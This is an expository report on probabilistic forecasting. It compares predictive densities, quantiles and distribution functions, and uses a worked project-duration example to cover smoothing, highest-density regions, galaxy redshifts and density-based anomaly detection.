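# Predictive densities, quantiles and distribution functions in probabilistic forecasting, and which estimators give smooth densities

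## A predictive distribution and three ways to describe it

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of an uncertain quantity, whereas an ordinary forecast gives a single value. Meteorologists make probabilistic forecasts of rainfall, energy companies of electricity prices, and astronomers of the redshifts of galaxies. When the quantity is continuous, the forecaster must choose how to describe the probabilities. Some forecasters publish a few quantiles, which are the values that the outcome will fall below with stated probabilities. Others give a cumulative distribution function (CDF), which rises from 0 to 1 as the outcome grows, or a probability density, such as the bell curve.

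Statisticians disagree about how much the choice matters. Gao and Hastie (2021), in *LinCDE*, argue that smooth density curves are more useful than quantiles or CDFs because they show skewness and multiple peaks and can be used to compute class probabilities and flag outliers. They also warn that a density converted from estimated quantiles or an estimated CDF is usually bumpy. To assess that claim, we need exact definitions and an example simple enough to compute by hand.

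### What a single number leaves out

Suppose a firm wants to know how many weeks a project will take, and nearly everything depends on one supplier. If the parts arrive on time, the work takes about 10 weeks, give or take one. If they arrive late, it takes about 20, give or take two. The forecaster puts the chance of punctual parts at 60%. The duration Y then follows a mixture of two normal distributions:

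0.6 N(10, sd 1) + 0.4 N(20, sd 2)

Its mean is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 weeks. Each scenario contributes its own variance plus the squared distance of its mean from 14, weighted by its probability, so the total variance is 0.6 × (1² + 4²) + 0.4 × (2² + 6²) = 26.2 and the standard deviation is about 5.1 weeks.

A forecaster who has to give one number might report the mean, 14 weeks, because it minimises the expected squared error. However, the probability of finishing between week 13 and week 15 is only about 0.3%. A forecaster who wants to minimise the expected absolute error would report the median, 11.0 weeks, and one who wants the most likely duration would report the mode, 10 weeks.

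All three forecasters believe the same thing about the project, even though their numbers differ. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, treats this as a common source of confusion in practice and cites the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams on its cause. People who ask for a "best prediction" rarely define "best", so some forecasters report means, others medians or modes, and others a quantile chosen because errors in one direction matter more than errors in the other. A manager who hears "14" from one colleague and "11" from another can't tell whether they disagree.

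Real data behave this way too. *The Modal Age of Statistics* (Chacón, 2018) uses each waiting time between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser to predict the next. After a wait of 70 minutes or more, the next wait tends to be around either 55 or 80 minutes. The ordinary regression line runs between these two groups, where there are few observations.

Tedesco and Finazzi (2026) note in *Agentic Distributional Regression* that the mean alone does not describe the spread, skewness, tails or modes of the outcome. Some software computes an approximate distribution for every case but returns only its mean by default. *Regression should predict full distributions*, by the newsletter author mindfulmodeler, gives two examples, TabPFN and TabICL. Both are tabular foundation models (networks pretrained on many, mostly synthetic, tables that predict on a new table without retraining).

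Point forecasts are still useful. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes a full distribution as the most complete account of uncertainty, but finds a mean or a particular percentile more useful for many decisions and reports. If the firm needs one date for a contract, it can always compute that date from the distribution, but it cannot recover the distribution from the date.

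### The conditional distribution

Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic forecasting*, define a probabilistic forecast as a predictive probability distribution over future quantities or events. The forecaster bases it on what is known about the case, such as the size of the team, the scope of the work and the supplier's record. Statisticians call these known quantities covariates and write them x. The goal is to estimate the distribution of the outcome Y given x, which can change shape from one case to the next.

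A second project is identical except for a better supplier, which raises the chance of parts arriving on time from 60% to 90%. The mean drops from 14 weeks to 11, but each scenario takes as long as before and only their probabilities have changed. Someone who models only the mean will miss this and conclude that a good supplier shortens projects by three weeks.

Estimating a distribution conditional on x is also much harder than drawing a histogram. Gao and Hastie note that a dataset often contains at most one observation with a given combination of covariates. An estimator therefore has to use data from similar cases or rely on an assumed structure to produce a distribution.

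### Density, CDF and quantile function

Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, use the usual definition of the density f(y|x), in which the probability that Y falls in any set A is the integral of f(y|x) over A, or the area under the curve there. The height of the curve at a point is therefore a probability per unit of y, not a probability. In the running example, the density at 10 weeks is about 0.24 per week, or about 0.034 per day. At 14 weeks it is about 0.001 per week, roughly 250 times lower than at 10.

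The CDF, F(y|x), is the probability that the outcome is at most y. For the project, F(12) is about 0.59, so the firm has a 59% chance of finishing within 12 weeks.

The quantile function Q(u|x) answers the reverse question: by what week will the project be finished with probability u? Evaluated at the nine deciles, it gives:

| u | Q(u), weeks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 10.0 |
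| 0.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 11.0 |
| 0.6 | 13.4 |
| 0.7 | 18.7 |
| 0.8 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 21.3 |

Moving between the three takes only calculus. Adding up the density from the far left to y gives the CDF, so the density is the slope of the CDF:

f(y|x) = ∂F(y|x)/∂y

The quantile function is the inverse of the CDF. A CDF with a flat stretch or a jump has no ordinary inverse, so Staudte (2016), in *The Shapes of Things to Come*, uses the general definition, here with the covariates written in:

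Q(u|x) = inf{y : F(y|x) ≥ u}

In words, Q(u|x) is the smallest outcome at which the CDF has reached u. The remaining conversion links the quantile function to the density. Where F is continuous and increasing, F(Q(u)) = u. Differentiating both sides with respect to u gives f(Q(u)) × Q′(u) = 1, and so

Q′(u) = 1 / f(Q(u))

*Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) gives the same relation with covariates. According to Staudte, Emanuel Parzen called Q′ the quantile density function and John Tukey called it the sparsity index. Tukey's name is more descriptive because Q′ is large where outcomes are sparse.

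The same feature of the project's distribution can look very different in each form. Outcomes are dense near 10 weeks, where Q′(0.3) is about 4.2 weeks per unit of probability, so raising the required certainty by one percentage point pushes the deadline back by only 0.04 weeks, or seven hours. But raising it from 60% to 61% moves the deadline from 13.4 weeks to 16.1, because few outcomes fall between those times. The density has a valley between two peaks in this region. The CDF is nearly level, rising from 0.586 at week 12 to 0.609 at week 16, while the quantile function rises steeply.

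Peaks are harder to see in Q, and few readers would find them by eye. Differentiating the last formula again gives Q″(u) = −f′(Q(u)) / f(Q(u))³, which is zero wherever the density's slope is zero. The inflection points of Q therefore correspond to local maxima or minima of the density, as Jacobsen and Neumeyer (2026) observe in *Local polynomial estimation of quantile density functions*. The project's quantile function has three inflection points. Two are at the peaks, near u = 0.3 and u = 0.8, and the third is at the bottom of the valley, at 13.7 weeks and u just above 0.6.

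### What the dispute is about

Gao and Hastie describe the density, quantile function and CDF as three ways to characterise a single conditional distribution. When a density exists and all three functions are exact, each determines the other two, so they contain the same information. There must be some other reason to prefer one form over another, and there are several possible ones.

Forecasters seldom exchange whole functions. Tedesco and Finazzi note that in quantile regression the full quantile function determines the distribution, but in practice analysts estimate quantiles at only a finite set of levels. Forecast hubs, the shared repositories where many teams submit predictions of the same events, also work with finite lists. The hub documentation page *Model output* lists formats for means, medians, quantiles, CDF values, category probabilities and random samples, but none for a density.

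*FIRE* (2026), which describes a method that uses nine deciles as a coarse summary of a forecast, proves a bound on how closely exact quantiles determine the CDF. For quantiles at K evenly spaced levels, a step function that rises by 1/K at each quantile stays within 1/(K+1) of the true CDF everywhere. Nine deciles therefore determine the CDF to within 0.1. *FIRE* notes that this does not mean nine quantiles identify an arbitrary distribution or determine its skewness.

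The nine deciles constrain the density even less. They fix the total probability between neighbouring deciles but not how it is spread within each gap, so any conversion to a density has to assume how it is spread. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a newer version of TabICL, gives one workable method. The method makes the CDF a straight line between neighbouring quantiles, so the density there is constant and equals the difference in probability divided by the difference in outcome. It adds exponential tails beyond the outermost quantiles.

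Applied to only the project's nine deciles, this recipe gives a constant density of 0.1 / (18.65 − 13.41), or about 0.019, from week 13.4 to week 18.7. The true density rises from about 0.001 to 0.064 over that interval, so the converted value at week 14 is about twenty times too high. The deciles also don't determine the upper tail, beyond putting 10% of the probability above 21.3 weeks. The 99th percentile is 23.9 weeks, but the same deciles would be consistent with 30.

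A long enough list of exact quantiles would solve all of these problems. But real forecasts are estimated, and taking the slope of an estimated curve magnifies its small errors. The choice of form may also matter in use, because people read some of these graphs more easily than others, some decisions need only a single quantile, and the scoring rules that grade forecasts have different requirements for each form.

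### Point masses

The three forms are no longer equivalent when the forecast has a point mass, which is a single value with positive probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the firm cancels the project on the first morning, and that its records count this as a duration of zero. The CDF can represent this by jumping from 0 to 0.05 at zero, and the quantile function by equalling zero for every u up to 0.05. No ordinary density can represent the forecast, because the area under a curve above a single point is always zero.

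Outcomes like this are common. Daily rainfall, for example, is exactly zero on many days. *Additive Density Regression* (Maier, Fottner and colleagues, 2025) studies the woman's share of a couple's total labour income in Germany. This share varies continuously among double-earner couples but has point masses at 0 and 1, where only one partner earns.

An ordinary density is defined relative to length, so probability is height times width. Maier and colleagues instead use a reference measure that combines length with separate weights at 0 and 1. The density at those two points then represents a probability mass, and the curve between them works as usual. This approach is sound and produces interpretable plots of the whole distribution, but the analyst has to know in advance where the point masses are. A CDF or quantile function can be used without knowing this, and works in the same way even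 when every outcome is discrete. In that case, as Staudte describes, both F and Q are step functions.

### What counts as smooth

This report calls a density smooth if it is continuous, has a continuous slope, and has no steps, spikes or wiggles that come from the estimator or the sample. Anyone can check the first two conditions from the density's formula, but the third depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows for real data.

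A density estimate can have a continuous slope, and so be smooth in the mathematical sense, yet still have modes that the true density lacks. The standard example is the kernel density estimator, which places a small bump, often a bell curve, on every observation and averages the bumps. With bell-shaped bumps, the estimate has a continuous slope whatever the data. But when Chacón drew 10,000 observations from a density with three modes and used too small a bandwidth, the setting that controls the width of each bump, the estimate had eight modes. *On the number of modes of Gaussian kernel density estimators* (2024) attributes such extra modes to random variation in the sample. Averaging pulls the estimate towards a single broad mode, and the extra modes multiply wherever random variation outweighs this systematic effect.

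Artefacts are easiest to identify in simulations, where the true density is known. Izbicki and Rodrigues generated data from a two-component normal mixture whose means, variances and weights change with the covariates, much like the project example. Two of the estimators they plotted, a neural network method and one based on random forests, showed spurious peaks or roughness at moderate sample sizes.

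Modes are harder to count with real data. Chacón reports a 1988 result by David Donoho that a sample can support a lower bound on the number of modes in a distribution, such as "at least three", but never an upper bound. This is because for any density there are others with many more peaks that are nearly indistinguishable from it on a finite sample.

A smoother estimate is not always safer, because smoothing can remove real features of a density. The peaks at 10 and 20 weeks in the project's density are real, and a good estimator should keep them. If an estimator blurs the density with a bell curve whose standard deviation is five weeks, the two peaks merge into one hump with its top near 11.4 weeks, hiding the most important fact about the project. Some true densities are also not smooth. Waiting times with a hard minimum can have a density that jumps from zero at that minimum, and a smoothed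 version will put probability on waits that cannot occur.

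## What a density shows about skewness, multiple modes and classes

Gao and Hastie argue that smooth density curves make skewness and multiple modes visible. They add that practitioners can understand such plots and sometimes draw conclusions from them immediately, but they cite no study of readers. The project forecast allows a simple check because its formula gives the density's true shape.

### Skewness and modes in each form

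A plot of the project's density shows that the forecast stretches further to the right than to the left, and its two peaks may reflect two different scenarios.

In a CDF plot, the peaks appear only as two climbs on either side of the nearly level stretch, and readers have to translate steepness into likelihood. However, the height of the level stretch, 0.6, is the probability that the parts arrive on time. This probability is easy to misjudge from the density plot, where the first peak is three times as tall as the second, although the parts are only 1.5 times as likely to be on time as late. The second peak is disproportionately low because the late scenario spreads its probability over twice the width.

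A few quantiles are enough to show skewness. The project's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 9.0, 11.0 and 21.3 weeks, so the gap between the 50th and 90th is about five times the gap between the 10th and 50th. But these three percentiles can't show the second peak, because a lognormal curve shifted to start at 8.6 weeks has the same three percentiles and only one peak. That curve puts about 9% of the probability between weeks 13 and 15, while the true figure is 0.3%.

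Nine deciles do better. The project's deciles are about half a week apart around week 10, the next two gaps are 2.4 and 5.3 weeks, and the last two are 1.3 weeks each. A careful reader can infer that there is a cluster on each side of a sparse region. But the deciles don't reveal the second cluster for the project with the better supplier, where late parts have a probability of only 10%. Its ninth decile is 13.7 weeks, which is before the late scenario begins. A density plot would have a small hump around week 20, where that scenario is centred.

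A long enough list of exact quantiles would describe the same shape, but a reader would have to convert it to a density to see both peaks. This objection to Gao and Hastie therefore applies more to how to store or estimate a forecast than to how to show it.

### Highest-density regions

Intervals can hide a gap too. The project's central 80% interval runs from the first decile to the ninth, from 9.0 to 21.3 weeks, and includes the whole valley between the peaks. A highest-density region keeps only the outcomes with the highest density. Scrucca, in *Highest Density Region (HDR) Levels*, gives the definition that the statistician Rob Hyndman published in 1996, here with the covariates written in:

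R = {y : f(y|x) ≥ c}, where c is the largest constant for which P(Y ∈ R | x) ≥ 1 − α

*Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions* (O'Neill, 2022) proves that a region built this way is the smallest one with its probability. Any other region of the same length replaces some outcomes with density above c by outcomes with density below c, so it has a lower probability.

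To find the region, imagine lowering a horizontal line across the density plot until the stretches where the curve is above the line contain the required probability. For 80%, the line stops at a density of 0.054 per week and the region has two pieces:

- 8.3 to 11.7 weeks, with a probability of 55%
- 18.2 to 21.8 weeks, with a probability of 25%

Together they cover 7.0 weeks, against 12.3 for the central interval. The 6.5 weeks between the pieces hold only 10% of the probability.

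O'Neill calls this the up-down method and notes that software usually carries it out on a grid of points, which makes it approximate. The alternative fixes the probability and moves the endpoints until the region is as short as possible. It tends to be more accurate, but the user must know in advance how many pieces the region has.

Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, illustrate the same contrast with an artificial dataset whose outcomes form two branches. A symmetric interval around the mean covers a region with no outcomes. *Old Faithful Geyser example* compares two boxplots of the geyser's eruption durations. One is an ordinary boxplot, which summarises the quartiles. The other, which Hyndman designed around highest-density regions, shows two groups of durations.

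These groups do not always appear. Gao and Hastie estimated the density of an eruption's duration given the wait before it, using 299 observations from August 1985. The distribution has one mode after waits of less than 70 minutes and two after longer waits. This change is visible in the scatter plot of the raw data, so it does not depend on how much the estimator smooths. Hyndman's software package hdrcde can show the change in a single plot by drawing the highest-density region for each waiting time.

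One advantage of the central interval is that it leaves 10% on each side, so the firm knows it has a 10% chance of running past 21.3 weeks. The highest-density region leaves 2.5% below, 7.5% above and 10% in the gap, but the firm can't tell this from the endpoints alone.

### Modes that depend on smoothing or units

Too little smoothing creates false peaks in a density plot, as in Chacón's simulation, and a false peak can add a false piece to a highest-density region.

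A population can contain two distinct groups without its density having two modes. Men and women are too close in height for their combined heights to be bimodal, according to a 2002 paper by Schilling and colleagues that Gao and Hastie cite, although textbooks use this example to illustrate bimodality. An equal mixture of two normal curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. In US health survey data, Gao and Hastie found that the histogram for white teenagers was slightly bimodal, while their density estimate without sex as a covariate was on the borderline between one mode and two. In such a case, a small change in smoothing can change the number of modes. Including sex as a covariate explained the shape.

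Transforming the outcome, for example by taking its logarithm, can also change the number of modes. If f(y|x) is the density of a cost y, the density of its logarithm at log y is y × f(y|x). The factor y raises the curve at high costs relative to low ones, which can add or remove a peak.

Suppose half of an insurer's claims are minor, with a median of €1,000, and half are major, with a median of €20,000. Each group is lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logs. The density has two peaks on the log scale, near €1,000 and €20,000, but only one in euros, near €370. Both plots are correct, because the number of modes depends on the scale.

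This matters in practice because Gao and Hastie recommend transforming heavy-tailed outcomes, often with a logarithm or cube root, then estimating the density and converting it back. Highest-density regions also change under such transformations. Quantiles do not have this problem, since the median of log cost is the log of the median cost.

### Class probabilities from Bayes' rule

Gao and Hastie's second argument concerns classification. Suppose there are several classes, f_k(y|x) is the density of the outcome in class k, and π_k is the share of that class among cases with covariates x. Bayes' rule then gives

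P(class k | y, x) = π_k f_k(y|x) / Σ_j π_j f_j(y|x)

Suppose the firm finds an old project that took 14 weeks, but nobody recorded whether the parts were late. The on-time class contributes 0.6 × 0.00013, or about 0.00008, and the late class 0.4 × 0.0022, or about 0.00089. The probability that the parts were late is therefore 0.00089 / 0.00097, or 92%. For a project that took 13 weeks, the same calculation gives 6%.

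The firm could also estimate this probability directly. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two contributions gives the log odds of late parts:

0.375y² − 5y − 1.10

A logistic regression on y and y² can estimate these three coefficients without estimating either density. Estimating the densities requires two means, two standard deviations and a class share, and the result depends on the tails of both curves. If the on-time standard deviation were 1.2 weeks instead of 1, the probability at 14 weeks would fall from 92% to 53%. Few projects end near week 14, so the logistic regression would also have little data there, but it estimates three quantities instead of five.

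Separate class densities are more useful when the classes themselves change than when only their shares do. If some parts begin to arrive on time but faulty, the firm can estimate one new density and keep the other two. With the better supplier, only the class shares change, and the probability of late parts given a 14-week duration drops to 65%. A direct classifier can make the same correction by subtracting ln 6 from its log odds.

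CDFs are often enough too. If the firm rounds durations to whole weeks, "14 weeks" means between 13.5 and 14.5, and subtracting each class's CDF value at 13.5 from its value at 14.5 gives the probability of that interval in that class. Bayes' rule then gives an 87% chance of late parts. The calculation requires densities only when a continuous outcome is observed exactly.

### Galaxy redshifts

Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. Measuring redshift precisely takes a spectrum, but *Conditional Density Estimation Tools in Python and R* (Dalmasso, Pospisil and colleagues, 2019) reports that astronomers have observed at least 99% of catalogued galaxies only through photometry, which records brightness through a few colour filters. Galaxies at very different redshifts can have the same colours,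 so astronomers have a practical reason to want more than a single number as an estimate of redshift.

A single estimate ignores this ambiguity. *Estimating the Redshift Distribution of Photometric Galaxy Samples II* (2008) explains that when a nearby and a distant galaxy look alike, an estimator gives both roughly the same redshift, which is too high for the nearby one and too low for the distant one. Such errors are still common. *Photometric Redshift Estimation for Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2025) compares eight algorithms and finds that about 10% of the estimates from six-filter data were outliers. *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Hartley and Paltani, 2026) reports tests of both the single estimates and the probability distributions from the Euclid space telescope's data.

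The ambiguity matters most when a later calculation is nonlinear. In weak gravitational lensing, the gravity of a nearer galaxy slightly distorts the image of a more distant one. The strength of the effect is zero for a galaxy in front of the lens, rises steeply just behind it and then levels off. Izbicki, Lee and Freeman (2016), in *Photo-z Estimation*, point out that the lensing strength g at the expected redshift differs from the expected lensing strength. The remedy is to average over the density:

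E[g(Z)|x] = ∫ g(z) f(z|x) dz

The project has a similar problem if the firm pays a penalty of €1,000 for each week beyond week 15. At the mean duration of 14 weeks, the penalty is zero, but the expected penalty is about €2,000.

*Precision photometric redshift calibration for galaxy-galaxy weak lensing* (2007) measures how much averaging helps, using galaxies with redshifts known from spectra. A bias of −0.131 means the estimated lensing signal is 13.1% too weak. ZEBRA is a program for estimating redshifts from photometry.

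| Lens galaxies | ZEBRA, single redshift | ZEBRA, full density | Neural network, single redshift | Nearest neighbours, full density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest stellar mass | −0.018 | +0.013 | −0.039 | −0.001 |
| Highest stellar mass | −0.099 | −0.013 | −0.155 | −0.005 |
| Luminous red galaxies | −0.131 | −0.032 | −0.195 | −0.007 |

The ZEBRA columns give the cleaner comparison because both come from the same program. Using the full density removed about three quarters of the bias for luminous red galaxies but made little difference for the lenses of lowest mass. The last two columns differ in method as well as in the form of the forecast, so the improvement between them may not be due entirely to the density.

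One single-redshift method in the same study also had a bias of only −0.014 for the lenses of highest mass, because two errors happened to cancel. When the researchers corrected the method's average redshift error, the bias grew to −0.14.

In *Testing the accuracy of 3D-HST photometric redshift estimates as reference samples* (2020), by contrast, switching from single redshifts to averaged densities typically changed the mean lensing efficiency by 3% or less and left most of the bias. Possible causes of the bias include inaccurate prior assumptions and template spectra that match real galaxies poorly, and such errors affect the densities too.

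Many astronomers average the densities to estimate the redshift distribution of a whole sample. *How to obtain the redshift distribution from probabilistic redshift estimates* (2020) calls this mathematically inconsistent and proposes a hierarchical Bayesian method instead. Errors in the estimated redshift distribution bias estimates of the universe's properties, as *Forecasting the Impact of Source Galaxy Photometric Redshift Uncertainties* (2025) explains.

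Some applications do not need a density for each galaxy. *What Lies Beneath* (Wittman, 2009) found in simulations that one specially chosen number per galaxy reduces systematic error as the full density does. In a simplified test, *Photometric Redshift Probability Distributions for Galaxies in the SDSS DR8* (2011) removed the lensing bias using only the redshift distribution of the whole sample, but the statistical error increased.

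If the function g is known in advance, researchers can also estimate its expected value by ordinary regression. Izbicki, Lee and Freeman accept this, but their example involves about 500,000 lenses, each with its own function, and one good density per galaxy can be used with all of them. Tuning for a single function can also make the density estimate worse. In their test, averaging over seven similar galaxies gave a low lensing bias but poor densities, while averaging over 27 gave better densities but a higher bias. A series estimator, which builds the density from a sum of smooth functions, did well on both.

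Most of this evidence compares full distributions with single numbers, so it doesn't favour densities over quantiles or CDFs. The expected value of g can also be computed without a density, by integrating g(Q(u|x)) over u from 0 to 1. Averaging the project's late penalty over ten quantiles, the 5th, 15th and so on up to the 95th percentile, gives the same €2,000. Smoothness was not essential either, since the nearest-neighbour densities with the smallest biases in the table were counts in overlapping redshift bins.

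## Flagging unusual outcomes by density or by tail probability

Gao and Hastie's third argument is that densities can detect outliers, because an observation in a region of very low density is likely to be one. A firm might use this to find mistakes in its project records. Quantiles can also flag unusual outcomes, but the two approaches don't always flag the same ones.

### Tail flags and density flags

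A tail flag marks any outcome outside two chosen quantiles, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. For the project, these are 8.6 and 22.3 weeks.

A density flag marks outcomes where the density is low, but "low" needs a yardstick. A density of 0.001 per week is tiny for the project, yet it would be the peak of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 400 weeks. The highest-density value solves this problem. It is the total probability that the forecast gives to outcomes with the same density as the observed one or a lower density:

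H(y|x) = P( f(Y|x) ≤ f(y|x) | x )

*When lookout sees crackle* (2026) calls H the surprisal probability and treats an observation as an anomaly if H is below a chosen threshold α. Such an observation lies outside the highest-density region that contains probability 1 − α. If the forecast is right and the density has no flat stretches, H is uniform between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.1 therefore flags 10% of ordinary outcomes, the same share as the tail flag above.

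Suppose a project took 14 weeks. The CDF there is 0.6 × Φ(4) + 0.4 × Φ(−3), or about 0.60, where Φ is the standard normal CDF. This is close to the middle of the distribution, so the tail flag does not mark the project. The density, however, is 0.00097 per week, about 1/250 of its peak, and only three ranges have a density this low:

- below 6.7 weeks, with a probability of 0.027%
- 13.5 to 14 weeks, with 0.046%
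- above 25.9 weeks, with 0.059%

The highest-density value is their sum, about 0.0013, so the density flag marks the project even at a threshold of 0.01.

The tail flag can also mark an outcome that the density flag does not. A project that took 22.5 weeks is just outside the tail flag's limits, but its highest-density value is 0.12, so a density flag with a threshold of 0.1 does not mark it. The two flags agree for a bell curve. They differ most for a distribution like the exponential, whose density is highest at zero and falls from there. The tail flag marks the shortest 5% of waits, even though the density is highest for those waits.

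### When an unusual outcome is probably an outlier

A low highest-density value means that ordinary projects rarely look like this one. Whether the record is probably an error also depends on how common errors are and what durations they produce. appliedAI TransferLab, a machine learning group, explains this in an online review using a mixture of ordinary and anomalous cases.

Suppose 1% of the firm's records are typing errors, which are equally likely to show any duration from 0 to 40 weeks. At 14 weeks, the errors contribute a density of 0.01 × 0.025, or 0.00025, and the genuine records contribute 0.99 × 0.00097, or 0.00096. By Bayes' rule, the 14-week record has a 21% chance of being an error. If 5% of records were errors, the chance would be 58%. A 30-week record has a 99.9% chance of being an error even if only 1% of records are errors.

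Gao and Hastie's claim therefore holds for densities that are low enough, but how low depends on the errors. According to TransferLab, scoring by density usually assumes that anomalies are rare, overlap little with normal data and are not concentrated in one place. If the firm's software fills in "10 weeks" whenever someone leaves the field blank, those errors will be at the peak of the density and neither flag will find them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove more generally that any test on a single observation does no better than chance against some alternative distributions, even if the tester knows the true distribution of normal data.

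### Density depends on the measurement scale

Evans and Jang (2010), in *Invariant P-values for model checking*, point out that a flag based on density can change when the analyst transforms the outcome. Take an outcome whose logarithm is standard normal, and compare the values 4 and 0.05:

| Outcome | CDF | Density, raw scale | Density, log scale | H, raw scale | H, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
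| 4 | 0.917 | 0.038 | 0.153 | 0.083 | 0.166 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.161 | 0.003 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the density flag marks only the outcome 4 on the raw scale and only the outcome 0.05 on the log scale. The tail flag marks only the outcome 0.05 on both scales.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general objection. They propose a principle that, given unlimited data, a method's verdict should not change under any continuous, invertible transformation of the data. Densities violate it because they fall where a transformation stretches the axis and rise where it compresses it:

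density of g(Y) at g(y) = f(y) / |g′(y)|

If g is the forecast's own CDF, the slope g′ equals f, so the new density is 1 everywhere. The 14-week project becomes the value 0.60, with the same density as every other outcome. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to produce almost any ranking. They choose a positive score s(y) for each outcome and use a transformation with slope f(y)/s(y), which makes the new density exactly s(y).

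Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance doesn't help when the data have two or more dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a transformation can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the distribution unchanged. All these results assume the density is known exactly, so better estimation would not remove the problem.

#### Replies to the argument

According to TransferLab, reviewers for the machine learning conference ICLR rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with the principle. TransferLab also finds the principle too strong. It shows that, for a single continuous outcome, a method that satisfies the principle must choose a set of percentiles before seeing any data and flag whatever falls there.

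A tail flag marks outcomes at a fixed list of percentiles. Adding the 60th percentile to the list would catch the 14-week project, but 14 weeks is at the 90th percentile for the project with the better supplier, so no fixed list marks the gap in every forecast. A method that finds gaps between peaks has to give up the principle that the choice of scale shouldn't affect which outcomes are flagged. This seems reasonable if the analyst has a reason for choosing one scale over another.

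Le Lan and Dinh suggest making that reason explicit by dividing the density of normal data by an assumed density of anomalies. A transformation multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The calculation for typing errors uses such a ratio, so it gives 21% whether the firm works in weeks or in log weeks. It gives 17% if the errors are assumed to be spread evenly over log durations from 1 to 40 weeks, instead of evenly over weeks. Using an ordinary density flag amounts to assuming that anomalies are spread evenly along the analyst's chosen scale.

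Measurement accuracy can also suggest a scale. Evans and Jang note that real measurements have finite accuracy, so a continuous model approximates a discrete one. If the firm records whole weeks, "14 weeks" has a probability of 0.11%, and relabelling the weeks doesn't change that probability. Equal steps in weeks are then the natural choice. For an instrument with a constant percentage error, equal steps in the logarithm make more sense.

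#### Evidence from images and tables

Much of this debate began with image models. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, give higher densities to pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation error, since even an unlimited sample of animals and vehicles should contain no house numbers. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) show in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* that scale also matters. Converting 20 photographs to another colour format shifted their log densities by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, compared with an average gap of 1.07 between the two datasets. They propose scoring an observation by how strongly it would change the model's parameters. This score does not depend on the scale, because rescaling the data multiplies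 the density by a factor that does not involve the parameters, and that factor drops out when the log density is differentiated with respect to them.

Density scores work much better on tables than on images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a normalizing flow, a neural network that computes an exact density, on 47 datasets. It gave a normal row a higher density than an anomalous one 86% of the time on average, the best result among 14 methods. They attribute the contrast with images to tables having fewer variables and weaker correlations between them. However, they scored whole rows and trained only on normal ones, so their results do not show how well a forecast of one outcome given its covariates would find errors in messy records.

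### Checking thresholds on held-out data

A density flag relies on the density where it is lowest, which is where an estimator has the fewest observations and smoothing has a large effect. If an estimator blurs the project's density with a bell curve whose standard deviation is one week, probability spreads from both peaks into the valley, and the highest-density value at 14 weeks rises from 0.0013 to 0.010, while the CDF there stays at 0.60.

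*Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) describes its density-based method as robust to substantial errors in the assumed distribution. The method calculates minus the log density for each observation and then estimates how often values that large occur. Conformal methods make a similar comparison on data that the estimator has not seen, and come with a guarantee. Izbicki, Shimizu and Stern (2020), in *CD-split and HPD-split*, apply them to density level sets, meaning the outcomes whose density exceeds some cut-off. HPD-split works as follows:

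1. Split the past cases into two parts and estimate the density on one.
2. Compute the highest-density value of each outcome in the other part.
3. For a 90% region, find the value that 10% of these fall below.
4. For a new case, include every outcome whose highest-density value is at least as high as this cut-off.

The region then contains the new outcome with probability at least 90%, however poor the density estimate is. This requires only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A poor estimate makes the region larger or puts it in the wrong places, but does not reduce its average coverage.

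This guarantee is an average over all cases. Izbicki and colleagues give the example of a population in which 97.5% of cases have a standard deviation of 1 and the rest have a standard deviation of 10,000. The interval from −2.25 to 2.25 covers 95% of all outcomes but almost none in the high-variance group. No method can guarantee correct coverage for every x without strong assumptions.

CD-split uses the density itself as the score and sets a separate cut-off for each group of cases with similar estimated thresholds. It guarantees coverage within each group. Under further conditions, chiefly that the density estimate converges to the true density, both CD-split and HPD-split approach the true highest-density regions and correct coverage for nearly every case. In simulations with 20 covariates, a refined version of CD-split had the most accurate coverage for individual cases, with HPD-split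 slightly behind. More accurate density estimates generally gave smaller regions and better coverage.

The firm can use the same comparison to test one outcome. With n held-out projects, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of held-out projects with an equal or lower H) / (n + 1)

For the blurred estimate, p would settle near 0.003 given enough held-out projects, which corrects most of the error. But with 99 held-out projects, p can never be below 0.01, and the firm would need more than 750 to get as low as 0.0013. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that undetected errors among the held-out records usually raise the p-values, so the test misses more outliers but doesn't give more false alarms.

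A method calibrated only on average can also miss outcomes that are unusual only for their covariates. Bike rentals peak around 8:00 and 18:00, so a high count at night may be unusual even if it is common overall. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, give more weight to held-out cases with similar covariates. Since this leaves few relevant cases, they also use the cases under test, with weights that correct for possible anomalies among them. On bike rental data, their method found 57% of the artificial anomalies, while a method that weighted all hours equally found 26%. The share of false flags stayed below the 20% target.

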